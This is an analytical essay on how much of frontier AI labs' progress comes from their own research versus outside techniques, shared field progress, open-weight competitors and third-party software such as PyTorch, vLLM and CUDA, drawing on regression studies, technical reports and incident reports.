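Some techniques combine work from inside and outside a lab. DeepSeek found that the original hyper-connections often made training unstable when it stacked many layers, so it added a mathematical constraint that keeps signals from growing out of control. The original and improved versions count here as two techniques, one from outside and one from inside. A stricter researcher might count a single outside idea that DeepSeek modified, while a more generous one might give DeepSeek more credit because the original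 was of little use to it without the fix.

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined the language-model designs in Hugging Face's Transformers library, a widely used collection of open model code. Of the 48 designs added in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks of code from another model. Llama was the most common source, supplying 80 of the 288 reused blocks across the library. The attention code in Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines, two changed lines, and an optional setting that is off by default.

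The 39 out of 48 (81%) counts reuse of any other model, including earlier ones by the same company, so it doesn't measure the share that came from outside. Some of the reuse is also a matter of convenience, because since about 2024 the library's programmers have written new models as edits of existing ones. And changing even two lines of code can make a large difference in training.

### Weighting techniques by their gains

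Counting techniques gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor change to how word positions are encoded. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates how much some techniques contributed. The researchers trained small networks with and without particular features, then extrapolated the differences to the compute used in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They didn't test mixture of experts and relied on earlier estimates for it.

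| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data ("Chinchilla") | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

So the first two changes account for 88% of the gain. The 91% in MIT FutureTech's summary comes from an earlier version of the study, which extrapolated to the larger models of 2025.

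Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in 2022. So at least 88% of the measured gain came from outside Meta and DeepSeek, and that same share was Google DeepMind's own work if Google and DeepMind count as one lab. Counting the changes could not show such a large difference between labs, because these two would be only two entries in a long list.

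The measurements in the table leave out some techniques, including all four of Meta's contributions to Llama 3. Those contributions helped with longer texts, cleaner data, planning and the use of many chips, and the study either didn't test these benefits or couldn't express them as savings in training compute. Meta's gain share would look close to zero mainly because nobody had measured its techniques.

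Even the value of the Transformer is uncertain. An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), attributed about 20% of the gains over nine years to it, less than a third of the newer estimate. The newer figure rests on a long extrapolation. LSTMs and Transformers improve with compute at different rates, and when the researchers made that difference 25% smaller or larger, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain.

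The starting point matters even more when asking what drives a lab's progress today. Every leading lab had switched to Transformers years before 2025, so none could gain from switching again that year. The researchers illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year but stays at twofold over ordinary Transformers.

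A lab's share of its recent progress should therefore be measured from its previous model, which already used the Transformer and Chinchilla. Measured this way, a lab's smaller improvements account for more of the total. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives rough guesses for the gains since 2018, excluding those two changes: threefold from mixture of experts, up to 1.5-fold from five smaller changes, and twofold from everything else in the core learning algorithm, or ninefold altogether. The threefold figure includes a factor of 1.5 for DeepSeek's refinements, which would be about 18% of the total gain, counted in doublings. This is very speculative, because the factor of 1.5 came from a commenter's suggestion and the essay's author is not an expert on training language models.

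Barnett estimated the compute that went into developing each technique. Adding up his estimates, DeepSeek accounts for 49% of the research compute behind V3's techniques, and Meta for about 20% of that behind Llama 3's. But weighting techniques by compute mostly favors recent work, because the compute used in such experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. The Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the DeepSeek-V3 total, yet it was probably worth more than everything else on the list.

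Developers rarely publish the evidence needed to judge how much their newer techniques matter. In a random sample of 40 reports on open models, Türkoğlu found 73 claims that some part of the architecture or training was new. Only 19 came with a controlled test, in which the developers trained the model with and without the new part and kept everything else the same. Another 20 came with comparisons in which other things also changed, and 34 had no comparison. Language models coded the reports and no person has checked the results, so the exact numbers may be off.

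Untested techniques may still work, but Türkoğlu cites Narang and colleagues, who tried many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and found that most did not help. Some of the techniques in a count, whether from inside or outside the labs, may therefore have contributed nothing.

### What the lists leave out

Barnett's catalogue includes techniques that OpenAI and DeepMind published, but its largest gap is the techniques that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed and used only inside their own closed models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly discovers improvements that multiply the value of its compute. By his account, many are small (about 1.2-fold), some are about twofold, and a few are about tenfold. Six of the small ones would together be worth almost threefold if their effects multiplied. *The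 nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that his overall estimate is implausibly high and probably includes some gains from better hardware.

Even if Amodei's numbers are too high, closed labs clearly have techniques that aren't on any public list. They can also use everything that Meta, DeepSeek and universities publish, so a long list of secret techniques would not by itself mean that they invented a large share of the techniques they use.

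Barnett also left out post-training, where labs have been spending more compute. DeepSeek-V4's report lists an in-house post-training method, a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO, and an outside one, on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from other models' assessments of its answers. DeepSeek used distillation to combine several specialist models into one. It had trained those specialists itself, so its own models contributed to the final model in a way that a list of techniques would not show.

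Over-citation could push the count the other way, as Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own organisation's work. He gives DeepSeek's five out of 17 as an example, but that figure alone can't show a bias, since a lab that used more of its own techniques would produce the same result. Türkoğlu's findings suggest that developers of open models usually acknowledge what they borrow. He checked the credits in seven reports, and all named the sources of the parts he looked at. He also examined five cases in which a report might have given an old technique a new name, and found none that hid where the technique came from.

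DeepSeek-V4's report names no source for two familiar techniques from outside the company. RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size, and sliding windows limit attention to nearby words. Including both in the count would lower DeepSeek's share from six of 15 (40%) to six of 17 (35%).

Tuning is harder to count. DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads in V3 to suit Nvidia's H800 chip. Z.ai wanted to run its model on other hardware, so it made each head a third larger and used a third fewer heads. This reduced the computation needed to generate text without increasing the computation needed for training. Nobody would list this change as a new technique, but Z.ai had to make it to get the full benefit of DeepSeek's design. Labs need to repeat this kind of work whenever their chips or models change, and they do most of it in-house.

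Failed experiments are even less visible. Barnett counted only the compute behind published results, and he notes that unsuccessful attempts may have used much more. Suppose a lab tests twenty ideas, rejects nineteen of its own and adopts one from a university. The list of techniques in its next model would include one from outside and none from the lab. But its researchers would know that nineteen ideas didn't work, which can save them time on later models. A competitor that reads the technical report would have to find this out for itself.

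## How much better is one developer than what the whole field knows?

A list of techniques misses whatever a lab keeps secret, along with most of its tuning and failed experiments. That work should still affect how well the lab's models perform. If two developers use the same amount of compute in the same year and one's model scores much higher, that developer probably did something better. With enough models, researchers can estimate each developer's advantage without knowing its methods. But this only measures a developer's lead over others, which can be small even when a lab makes most of its progress by itself.

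### Comparing models with equal compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted the scores so that pure guessing would earn zero. For training compute, they multiplied each model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six, a standard approximation. They then fitted this equation:

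ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, so the left side is the logarithm of its odds of a right answer. Log-odds suit test scores better than percentages because a gain of five points is harder to make near 100% than near 50%. The terms on the right are:

- β₀, a constant
- β log₁₀(C), the effect of training compute C
- δ, the effect of the release period, which the researchers call shared progress
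- ν, the effect of the developer, which they call "secret sauce"
- ε, whatever is left over for the individual model

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times more compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. This multiplies the odds by 2.2 and would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

Any other effect can be converted into the amount of extra compute that would have done the same job:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

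For models released from July 2024 to March 2025, the period effect is 0.692 compared with the first year of the data. A developer in that first year would therefore have needed 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute to get the same score. The compute needed for a given score fell roughly 3.5-fold a year.

Developer effects convert in the same way. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in the last period, the equation predicts a score of 19% if a small developer made it and 30% if Google did. Google's effect is 0.627, so the small developer would need 6.2 times as much compute to catch up. The published coefficients give these factors for the ten developers that the study treats individually:

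| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |

All the factors are relative to a group of small developers, so the often-quoted 61-fold difference is between Nvidia and that group. Among the ten companies, the largest gap is about 27-fold, between Nvidia and DeepSeek.

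The estimates for the leading closed labs are too uncertain to tell us much. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI runs from one-fifth to about 550 times the small developers' efficiency. The effects for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek aren't statistically significant either.

DeepSeek's low rank may also be partly a mistake. The study puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 16 times what Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3. This is probably because the researchers counted all of V3's parameters, although V3 uses only about a twentieth of them for each token. A developer whose compute figures were all 16 times too high would look 16 times less efficient than it was.

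The small developers are also an odd baseline, because it already includes a good deal of the larger companies' know-how. Most models in the data are adaptations of other models, and 770 of them come from only 211 base models. Someone who adapts Llama, for example, starts with what Meta put into it.

Models from the same developer also differ a lot in efficiency. After accounting for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this gap comes from models that developers specialised for other tasks, and some from experiments that turned out well or badly. A company's average advantage is a poor guide to how efficient its next model will be.

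### What explains the differences between models

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to measure how much each factor matters. The factors overlap, since some developers also use more compute, so each factor's share depends on which is counted first. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, the developer alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 50%. If compute is counted first, it gets 40 points and the developer gets the remaining 10. If the developer is counted first, each gets 25. The Shapley method averages over the possible orders, giving 32.5 points to compute and 17.5 to the developer.

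In the full data, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for about 18%, and shared progress for only about 3%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among just the 122 models from the ten main developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the developer's falls to about 14%.

Shared progress could have been important despite the 3%, because the decomposition only accounts for differences between models, and a technique that every model uses can't explain any of those. If all 809 models had used the same method, its share would be zero even if it had given a hundredfold gain.

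Estimated shared progress also depends heavily on which models are included. The same conversion gives 7.5-fold for all models, 2.2-fold for the main developers' models, and 51-fold for the larger half of those. The 2.2-fold estimate isn't significantly different from no progress. Even in the full sample, all the gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third.

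Developer effects are no more stable. Nvidia ranks first across all models but last among the larger ones, where the formula implies that every other main developer is at least 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. That is not believable, and suggests that the data contain too few large models to rank their developers.

### Compute at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This comes from the best-scoring models in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for which compute's share was 77% and 88%. What drove progress is easier to see from the change between the two models, whose scores were 30.2% and 84.6%:

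| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The entries don't add up exactly because of rounding. Compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The negative entry means GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model.

Another explanation is that the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is too high. OpenAI hasn't published one, so the researchers relied on the website LifeArchitect.AI, whose estimates they used for 16 models. Its numbers imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a later model. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the coefficients stayed the same, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, which would still make it by far the largest source, and the penalty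 for the individual model would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5.

The researchers repeated the analysis without those 16 models, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model at the end. Compute was again the largest contributor, at 1.5 log-odds. This is hard to convert into a share of the total rise because the published table gives that total as 2.5, while the two models' scores imply 1.8 and the table's entries add up to 1.2.

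Methods matter more for small models. Among the main developers, the smallest training run that reached a score of 15% shrank 50-fold, and shared progress and the developer each contributed about half. But the final run in that comparison produced Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model of its own and training the result to imitate the original. The study's compute figure appears to cover only the imitation training, so part of the apparent saving is compute that Nvidia had already used on the larger model.

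The results also predate most of today's leading models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they added these models back, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. On a test of competition mathematics, shared progress was worth a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, so methods may matter more in the areas where reasoning models have improved most.

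### Why the developer effect isn't a lab's own share

The regression separates improvements by who benefits from them, regardless of who made them, so ν and δ shouldn't be read as the progress a lab made itself and the progress it got from others, respectively.

| What happens | The lab's own output? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A lab keeps a new method secret throughout | Yes | Developer effect |
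| A lab publishes a method and everyone adopts it | Yes, for that lab | Shared progress |
| Every lab secretly finds a different improvement of the same size | Yes | Shared progress |
| A lab writes software that lets it train on ten times as many chips | Yes | Compute |
| A lab buys better data than its rivals | No | Developer effect |
| A lab trains on a stronger model made by a rival | No | Developer effect |

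Microsoft is an example of how much the last two rows could matter. Its small Phi models learned partly from text written by OpenAI's models, so some of Microsoft's 61-fold "secret sauce" may have come from OpenAI. Google's estimated advantage, by contrast, leaves out the Transformer, because Google published it years before the data begin and every developer in the study could use it.

The term "shared progress" is also a little misleading, because it refers to improvement common to the field, whether or not anyone shared anything. If ten labs each doubled their efficiency with a different secret method, the regression would show a twofold gain for the field and no advantage for any of them.

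The regression also estimates a single advantage for each developer over the two and a half years. Suppose a lab was no more efficient than the small developers in 2023 but ten times as efficient by 2025. If its models were spread evenly over that time, its estimated advantage would be about threefold. The remaining difference would be counted as random error, with the early models doing worse than expected and the later ones better. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the effect of compute changed over time and found no significant change, but they had too few models to run the same test for developers.

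So the developer effect could be much larger or much smaller than a lab's own contribution. It is more useful for judging whether a lab has an advantage that others haven't managed to copy.

### How long does a lead last?

More recent evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their developers can't look inside the leading closed models, so the time they take to match those models' scores gives some idea of how long an advantage lasts.

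The usual way to measure how far an open model lags is to find the first public closed model that reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. When the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

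Most other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, compared with three months in an earlier analysis of its own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

How far a model seems to trail the frontier depends heavily on the tests used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model seemed only about two months behind. It scored almost as well as GPT-5.5 on a mathematics contest (97% against 100%), but much worse on a private test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against 78%). CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

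The same model can also lag by different amounts in different subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag at the upper end of that range for GLM-5.3, a later version.

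It isn't clear whether open models' lag is shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, concluded from outside data that the lag had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it falling from nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 to between two and three and a half months in mid-2026, but only on one index. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on the same index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Across 18 separate benchmarks, however, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind.

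### Reading a short lag

The open models' lag of two to eight months makes it unlikely that the leading labs have secret methods that give them a large and lasting advantage in the models they sell. If such methods existed and nobody could match them, the open models would have fallen further and further behind unless their developers had made up the difference with more compute, and those developers have generally had less.

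Developer effects are much weaker evidence of how much of a lab's progress comes from its own work. Suppose a leading lab's secret methods triple its efficiency every year, and all its rivals learn each method four months after the lab starts using it. At any moment, the lab is only 3^(4/12), or about 1.4, times as efficient as its rivals. Yet over two years, its own methods have made it nine times as efficient as it was. A study of developer effects would find the 1.4-fold lead and credit most of the rest to the whole field.

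A lab can also match another's score without copying its method. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about a ninth to a twelfth of GPT-5's training compute, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. The scores are compatible with Moonshot having learned some of OpenAI's methods, found better ones, trained on other models' answers, or any mixture of these.

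The timing sometimes makes copying less likely. In Epoch AI's example, a training run might take three months, which is longer than the 64 days between the releases of Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless Moonshot mainly trained an existing model further, it had probably settled on most of its methods before Fable 5.1 came out. It could have learned them from earlier models or developed them itself.

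Comparing public releases also misses part of the lead. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a closed lab waits three months to release a model and an open lab waits one, the open lab's real lag is two months longer than the gap between their release dates. A method a lab uses only in unreleased models wouldn't affect these measures.

### Catching up with less compute

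A lab with less compute than the leaders has to get more out of it to keep up. In Epoch AI's analysis, Anson Ho considers three ways to do this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than it helps the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, a leader with ten times the compute still has a tenfold advantage.

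Ho doubts that poorer labs can invent faster than richer ones. Poorer labs have a strong reason to save compute, and DeepSeek has found important ways to do so. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more at larger scales. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

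Copying can be quick even when the original developer reveals little. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Its system scored 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have used about half the compute. Ho also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the announcement of o1.

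Ho still thinks copying falls well short of making up for having a tenth of the compute. Richer labs copy too, especially from open models and academic papers. MiniMax and Z.ai's heavy spending on experiments would also make little sense if they could just adopt methods that others had tested. This argument is weaker than it looks, because copying a method also takes experiments, particularly when the original developer has published only hints. The spending does show that outside ideas haven't replaced these companies' own research.

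Ho thinks training on a stronger model's outputs helps poorer labs the most, perhaps enough to narrow the gap several-fold. He concludes that all three routes together probably don't close a tenfold gap, though he admits the evidence is limited.

Kimi K3 is harder to explain on this view. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it a true frontier model from a company with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI. He credited good work in known areas such as data, architecture and tools, rather than a single new idea like the reasoning method behind DeepSeek-R1. If he is right, most of what a lab needs to get within about three months of the frontier is public or can be worked out.

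### Sharing the cost of experiments

Open labs may also keep up by not repeating each other's work. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, argues that this gives Chinese labs a cost advantage. He cites two studies, one from the research institute Ai2 and one from Epoch AI, that put research and development at about 80% of the compute behind a leading model, with a wide margin of error. When a lab publishes a detailed report on what worked, its peers can spend less on testing the same idea.

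Labs could save a lot by not repeating each other's published experiments. Suppose five labs each have a budget of 100 units and spend 80 on research. If half of each lab's experiments repeat work another has already published, each could save 40 units and make the same model for 60. But nobody has measured how much real labs' research overlaps, and a lab will often want to repeat a test on its own model, as Z.ai did with DeepSeek's attention methods.

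Closed labs can read the same reports, but Lambert thinks they gain less because they are some months ahead and have often tried the ideas already. If he is right, sharing is most valuable among labs at a similar level, which would partly explain how open labs stay close to the frontier with less compute.

When labs share ideas, each lab invents a smaller fraction of the ideas it uses. If the five labs were equally productive and adopted everything the others published, each would have invented only a fifth of its methods. But each would still depend on its own staff to make those methods work together. Lambert says this is why Chinese labs haven't saved money by agreeing on one base model, since a developer has to fit the model to its own hardware, data and software, and keep changing all of them.

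The labs don't share everything, either. Companies often improve open tools privately, and the public versions fall behind. Lambert's main example is large-scale reinforcement learning for mixture-of-experts models, for which he says no fully open recipe exists. Each lab has to develop much of that software itself, even when its competitors have published their model designs.

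## How much of labs' software is written outside?

To train a model, a lab needs software that runs its machines, divides the work among thousands of chips and carries out the calculations. Other organisations probably wrote most of that code, but no frontier lab has published an inventory and no outside study has measured the share. The available evidence suggests that labs write their own software mainly where speed matters most, and build it on other organisations' code.

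### From the operating system to the inference server

These are the main layers, starting with those closest to the machine. A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip.

| Layer | What it does | Main packages and where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Runs programs on each machine | Linux (contributors worldwide) |
| Cluster software | Assigns jobs to machines | Kubernetes (Google, now a foundation), Ray (Anyscale, now a foundation) |
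| Chip platform | Lets programs use the chips | CUDA (Nvidia), ROCm (AMD) |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL (Nvidia), RCCL (AMD) |
| Compilers | Turn code into chip instructions | XLA (Google), Triton (OpenAI) |
| Kernels | Carry out operations such as attention | FlashAttention (Stanford researchers) |
| Training framework | Defines and trains the network | PyTorch (Meta, now a foundation), JAX (Google), Megatron-LM (Nvidia) |
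| Inference server | Runs the finished model for users | vLLM (UC Berkeley, now a foundation) |

Much of the evidence about the leading closed labs comes from job advertisements. Anthropic's *Performance Engineer, GPU* lists experience with CUDA, NCCL, Triton, FlashAttention, XLA, PyTorch and JAX as useful. Anthropic also names Kubernetes in an advertisement for inference engineers, and OpenAI names Kubernetes and either NCCL or RCCL.

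DeepSeek was more explicit in 2025, stating that its training framework relies on PyTorch and that it built its inference server from an early copy of vLLM. OpenAI's report on its open models, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), cites PyTorch, Triton and FlashAttention. Google trains its Gemini models with its own JAX, and Nvidia uses its own Megatron-LM for its Nemotron models. The PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* lists Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as recent projects that used Ray.

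The same package can be one lab's own output and outside code for another. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) described PyTorch as the company's main framework for research and products, but for OpenAI it is outside code. OpenAI developed the Triton language, and Meta now writes kernels in it for its own chip, MTIA. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) found that 17 of the less common kernels were generally about as fast as versions that experts had tuned in C++.

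Meta didn't write all of PyTorch. Yue and Nagle (2025) examined PyTorch's contribution records from April 2020 to September 2023 in *Igniting Innovation*. Meta's staff made up 34% of the 4,138 contributors but submitted over 70% of the commits (sets of code changes). Employees of 72 other companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, submitted about 7%.

Midway through that period, in September 2022, Meta handed control of PyTorch to the non-profit Linux Foundation. Participation by outside companies then rose by about a quarter, and the lasting increase came from chip makers. Yue and Nagle think these companies had been reluctant to invest while Meta could steer PyTorch in a direction that didn't suit their chips. Companies that only used PyTorch contributed no more than before. A lab that uses PyTorch therefore benefits from work that Meta and the chip makers pay for, whether or not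 it contributes.

Labs also add a good deal of their own software to what they take from outside. OpenAI's job posting *Software Engineer, Productivity* describes a team that maintains the core of the company's training and inference frameworks, and its *Technical Lead Manager* posting describes an in-house system that runs its largest training jobs, including GPT-5.5. But the duties in OpenAI's *Research Infrastructure Engineer* include tracing faults through PyTorch, so at least some of OpenAI's training software probably still runs on it.

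Inference servers vary more. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Anthropic runs its own inference server and kernels on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon serves models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen from a private copy of vLLM.

Labs' private copies of outside software are hard to classify. DeepSeek changed its copy of vLLM so heavily that it considered the result impractical to release. If credit goes to whoever last changed the software, this version is DeepSeek's own output, although its basic structure still comes from vLLM.

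### How to measure dependence

The most direct source would be a lab's package manifests, the files in which programmers list the outside packages a project needs. A software bill of materials lists every component of a finished program, including packages required only by other packages. Labs don't publish either for their internal systems.

Labs publish some of their code. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) traced the dependencies of 52 language models through their public repositories, mainly to find security flaws. The same method could show which packages each lab's public code imports. But a repository may include only the code outsiders need to run a model and omit the code used to train it.

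Contributor records show who writes a package, not who uses it. Contributor counts also depend on how a contributor is defined. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation* page reports 39,981 contributors to PyTorch, almost ten times as many as Yue and Nagle counted in the three and a half years they studied.

Job advertisements are weaker evidence, since they only show what software a lab would like applicants to know. For its *Software Engineer, GPT Infrastructure* job, OpenAI asks for familiarity with vLLM, SGLang (another inference server) "or comparable internal systems", which it could do whether or not it uses outside servers. Technical reports and official statements are more reliable but selective. DeepSeek had reason to thank the PyTorch and vLLM developers when it announced plans to work with open-source projects, but a lab has less reason to mention an ordinary database.

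### Counting packages and lines

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) came closest to a full inventory in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, though they did not inventory any actual lab's software. They listed the roles that software plays in an AI system, such as running training jobs or storing finished models, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each one. They kept only the 48 projects whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source, such as a lab's engineering blog. They then used each project's package manager to find the packages the project needed, the packages those needed, and so on.

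The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and list 4,664 packages as direct requirements. Those packages require others in turn, which brings the total to 11,508 packages. Together, the packages add another 309 million lines, almost four for every line in the projects themselves.

Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million are general infrastructure that isn't specific to AI, such as software for packaging and monitoring programs. The other 32 million, about 8% of the 392 million total, belong to projects for data, training and inference.

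These numbers don't measure what fraction of a lab's software comes from outside. Cesarano and Monperrus included only open-source projects, so the outside share of their collection is 100% by design. The collection also covers tools for building applications on top of a model, which a lab may not need to develop a model. And it misses some of the most important dependencies, because the researchers didn't follow the chain of dependencies for C and C++ projects, and package managers don't record software that loads only when a program runs, such as GPU drivers.

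*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) mapped a larger set of 13,486 packages related to language models on two public registries, with 28,704 dependencies between them. This count shows how much software is available, but it is even further from what a single lab uses, since no lab uses all of it.

Even a complete inventory of a lab's software would be a poor measure of its reliance on others. If a lab used all 392 million lines and wrote another 10 million itself, its own share would be 2.5%. If its coding agents then rewrote those 10 million lines as 40 million that did the same thing, its share would rise to 9% without any change in what the lab could do. Counting packages is no better, since one package can be a few lines for formatting dates and another can be PyTorch.

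### Essential software that adds no new progress

Linux is essential to nearly every training run, but it was just as essential to last year's runs. If a lab's new model is twice as efficient as its previous one and both ran on the same version of Linux, Linux contributed nothing to the improvement, so its gain share is zero. Its counterfactual share could still be very large if the lab had no substitute.

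Other outside software does bring new gains. According to the PyTorch Foundation's update, PyTorch 2.13 includes a way to calculate a model's training error with up to four times less peak GPU memory. Helion, another of the foundation's projects, produced an attention kernel that ran faster than FlashAttention-4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Any lab can use these improvements without having done the research.

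But studies that measure software progress through effective compute would miss much of the value of outside software, because they count only the arithmetic a method saves. FlashAttention calculates the same result as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of the chip's main memory, so it saves time without saving arithmetic. A lab that adopts it can do more training in a month with the same chips. The statistics would show this gain as extra computing power, although it came from free software.

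Outside programmers could account for a considerable part of a lab's yearly improvement even if studies of algorithmic efficiency attributed almost none of it to them. The same is true of the lab's own engineers when they write faster kernels. No published figures separate the contribution of outside programmers from that of the lab's engineers.

### When outside code fails

Incident reports can reveal dependencies that are otherwise easy to overlook. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The company traced the problem to redis-py, an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a database it used to cache user information.

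The library reused a pool of connections to the database. If OpenAI's server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the next request on that connection could receive the reply instead. Usually this only caused an error, but sometimes the data looked valid even though it belonged to someone else. The bug may have exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during one nine-hour period.

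A change OpenAI had made to its own server that morning also played a part. It caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made a rare fault much more common. OpenAI then wrote a patch and sent it to the library's maintainers. In its report, OpenAI said it "would not have been able to scale ChatGPT without Redis".

Anthropic had a similar problem with a vendor's code in August 2025. The company changed how Claude chose the next word, which set off a hidden bug in XLA:TPU, Google's compiler for its TPU chips. The bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to Anthropic's incident report, quoted in InfoQ (2025). Unlike OpenAI, which could repair the Redis library itself, Anthropic needed Google to correct the compiler, and it worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. Later that year, SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, was still urging Google to open-source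 the compiler.

Outside code can also let attackers in. In May 2026, malware in TanStack, a family of open-source packages for web developers, reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took a limited number of credentials but finds no evidence that they reached user data or altered the company's software. As a precaution, OpenAI replaced the certificates that identify its apps as genuine. SecurityWeek describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a library for web requests.

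These incidents prove that the labs used the packages, which a job advertisement can't do. They are much weaker evidence about research, because the faults affected products and office computers, and none of the companies reported a delay to a training run. They are also a biased sample, since packages that work well don't appear in incident reports.

### Replacing outside code with AI-written code

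If coding agents can write a substitute for an outside package, losing access to that package should matter less to a lab. *VibeTensor* (2026) tested this idea on a large scale. Coding agents generated a deep learning system with some of the same layers as PyTorch, from the commands a researcher types down to the code that manages a GPU's memory, and checked it with automated tests. But the system runs only on Linux and Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, so the agents replaced the framework but not the software below it. The project also falls well short of showing that a lab could trust such a system with a large training run.

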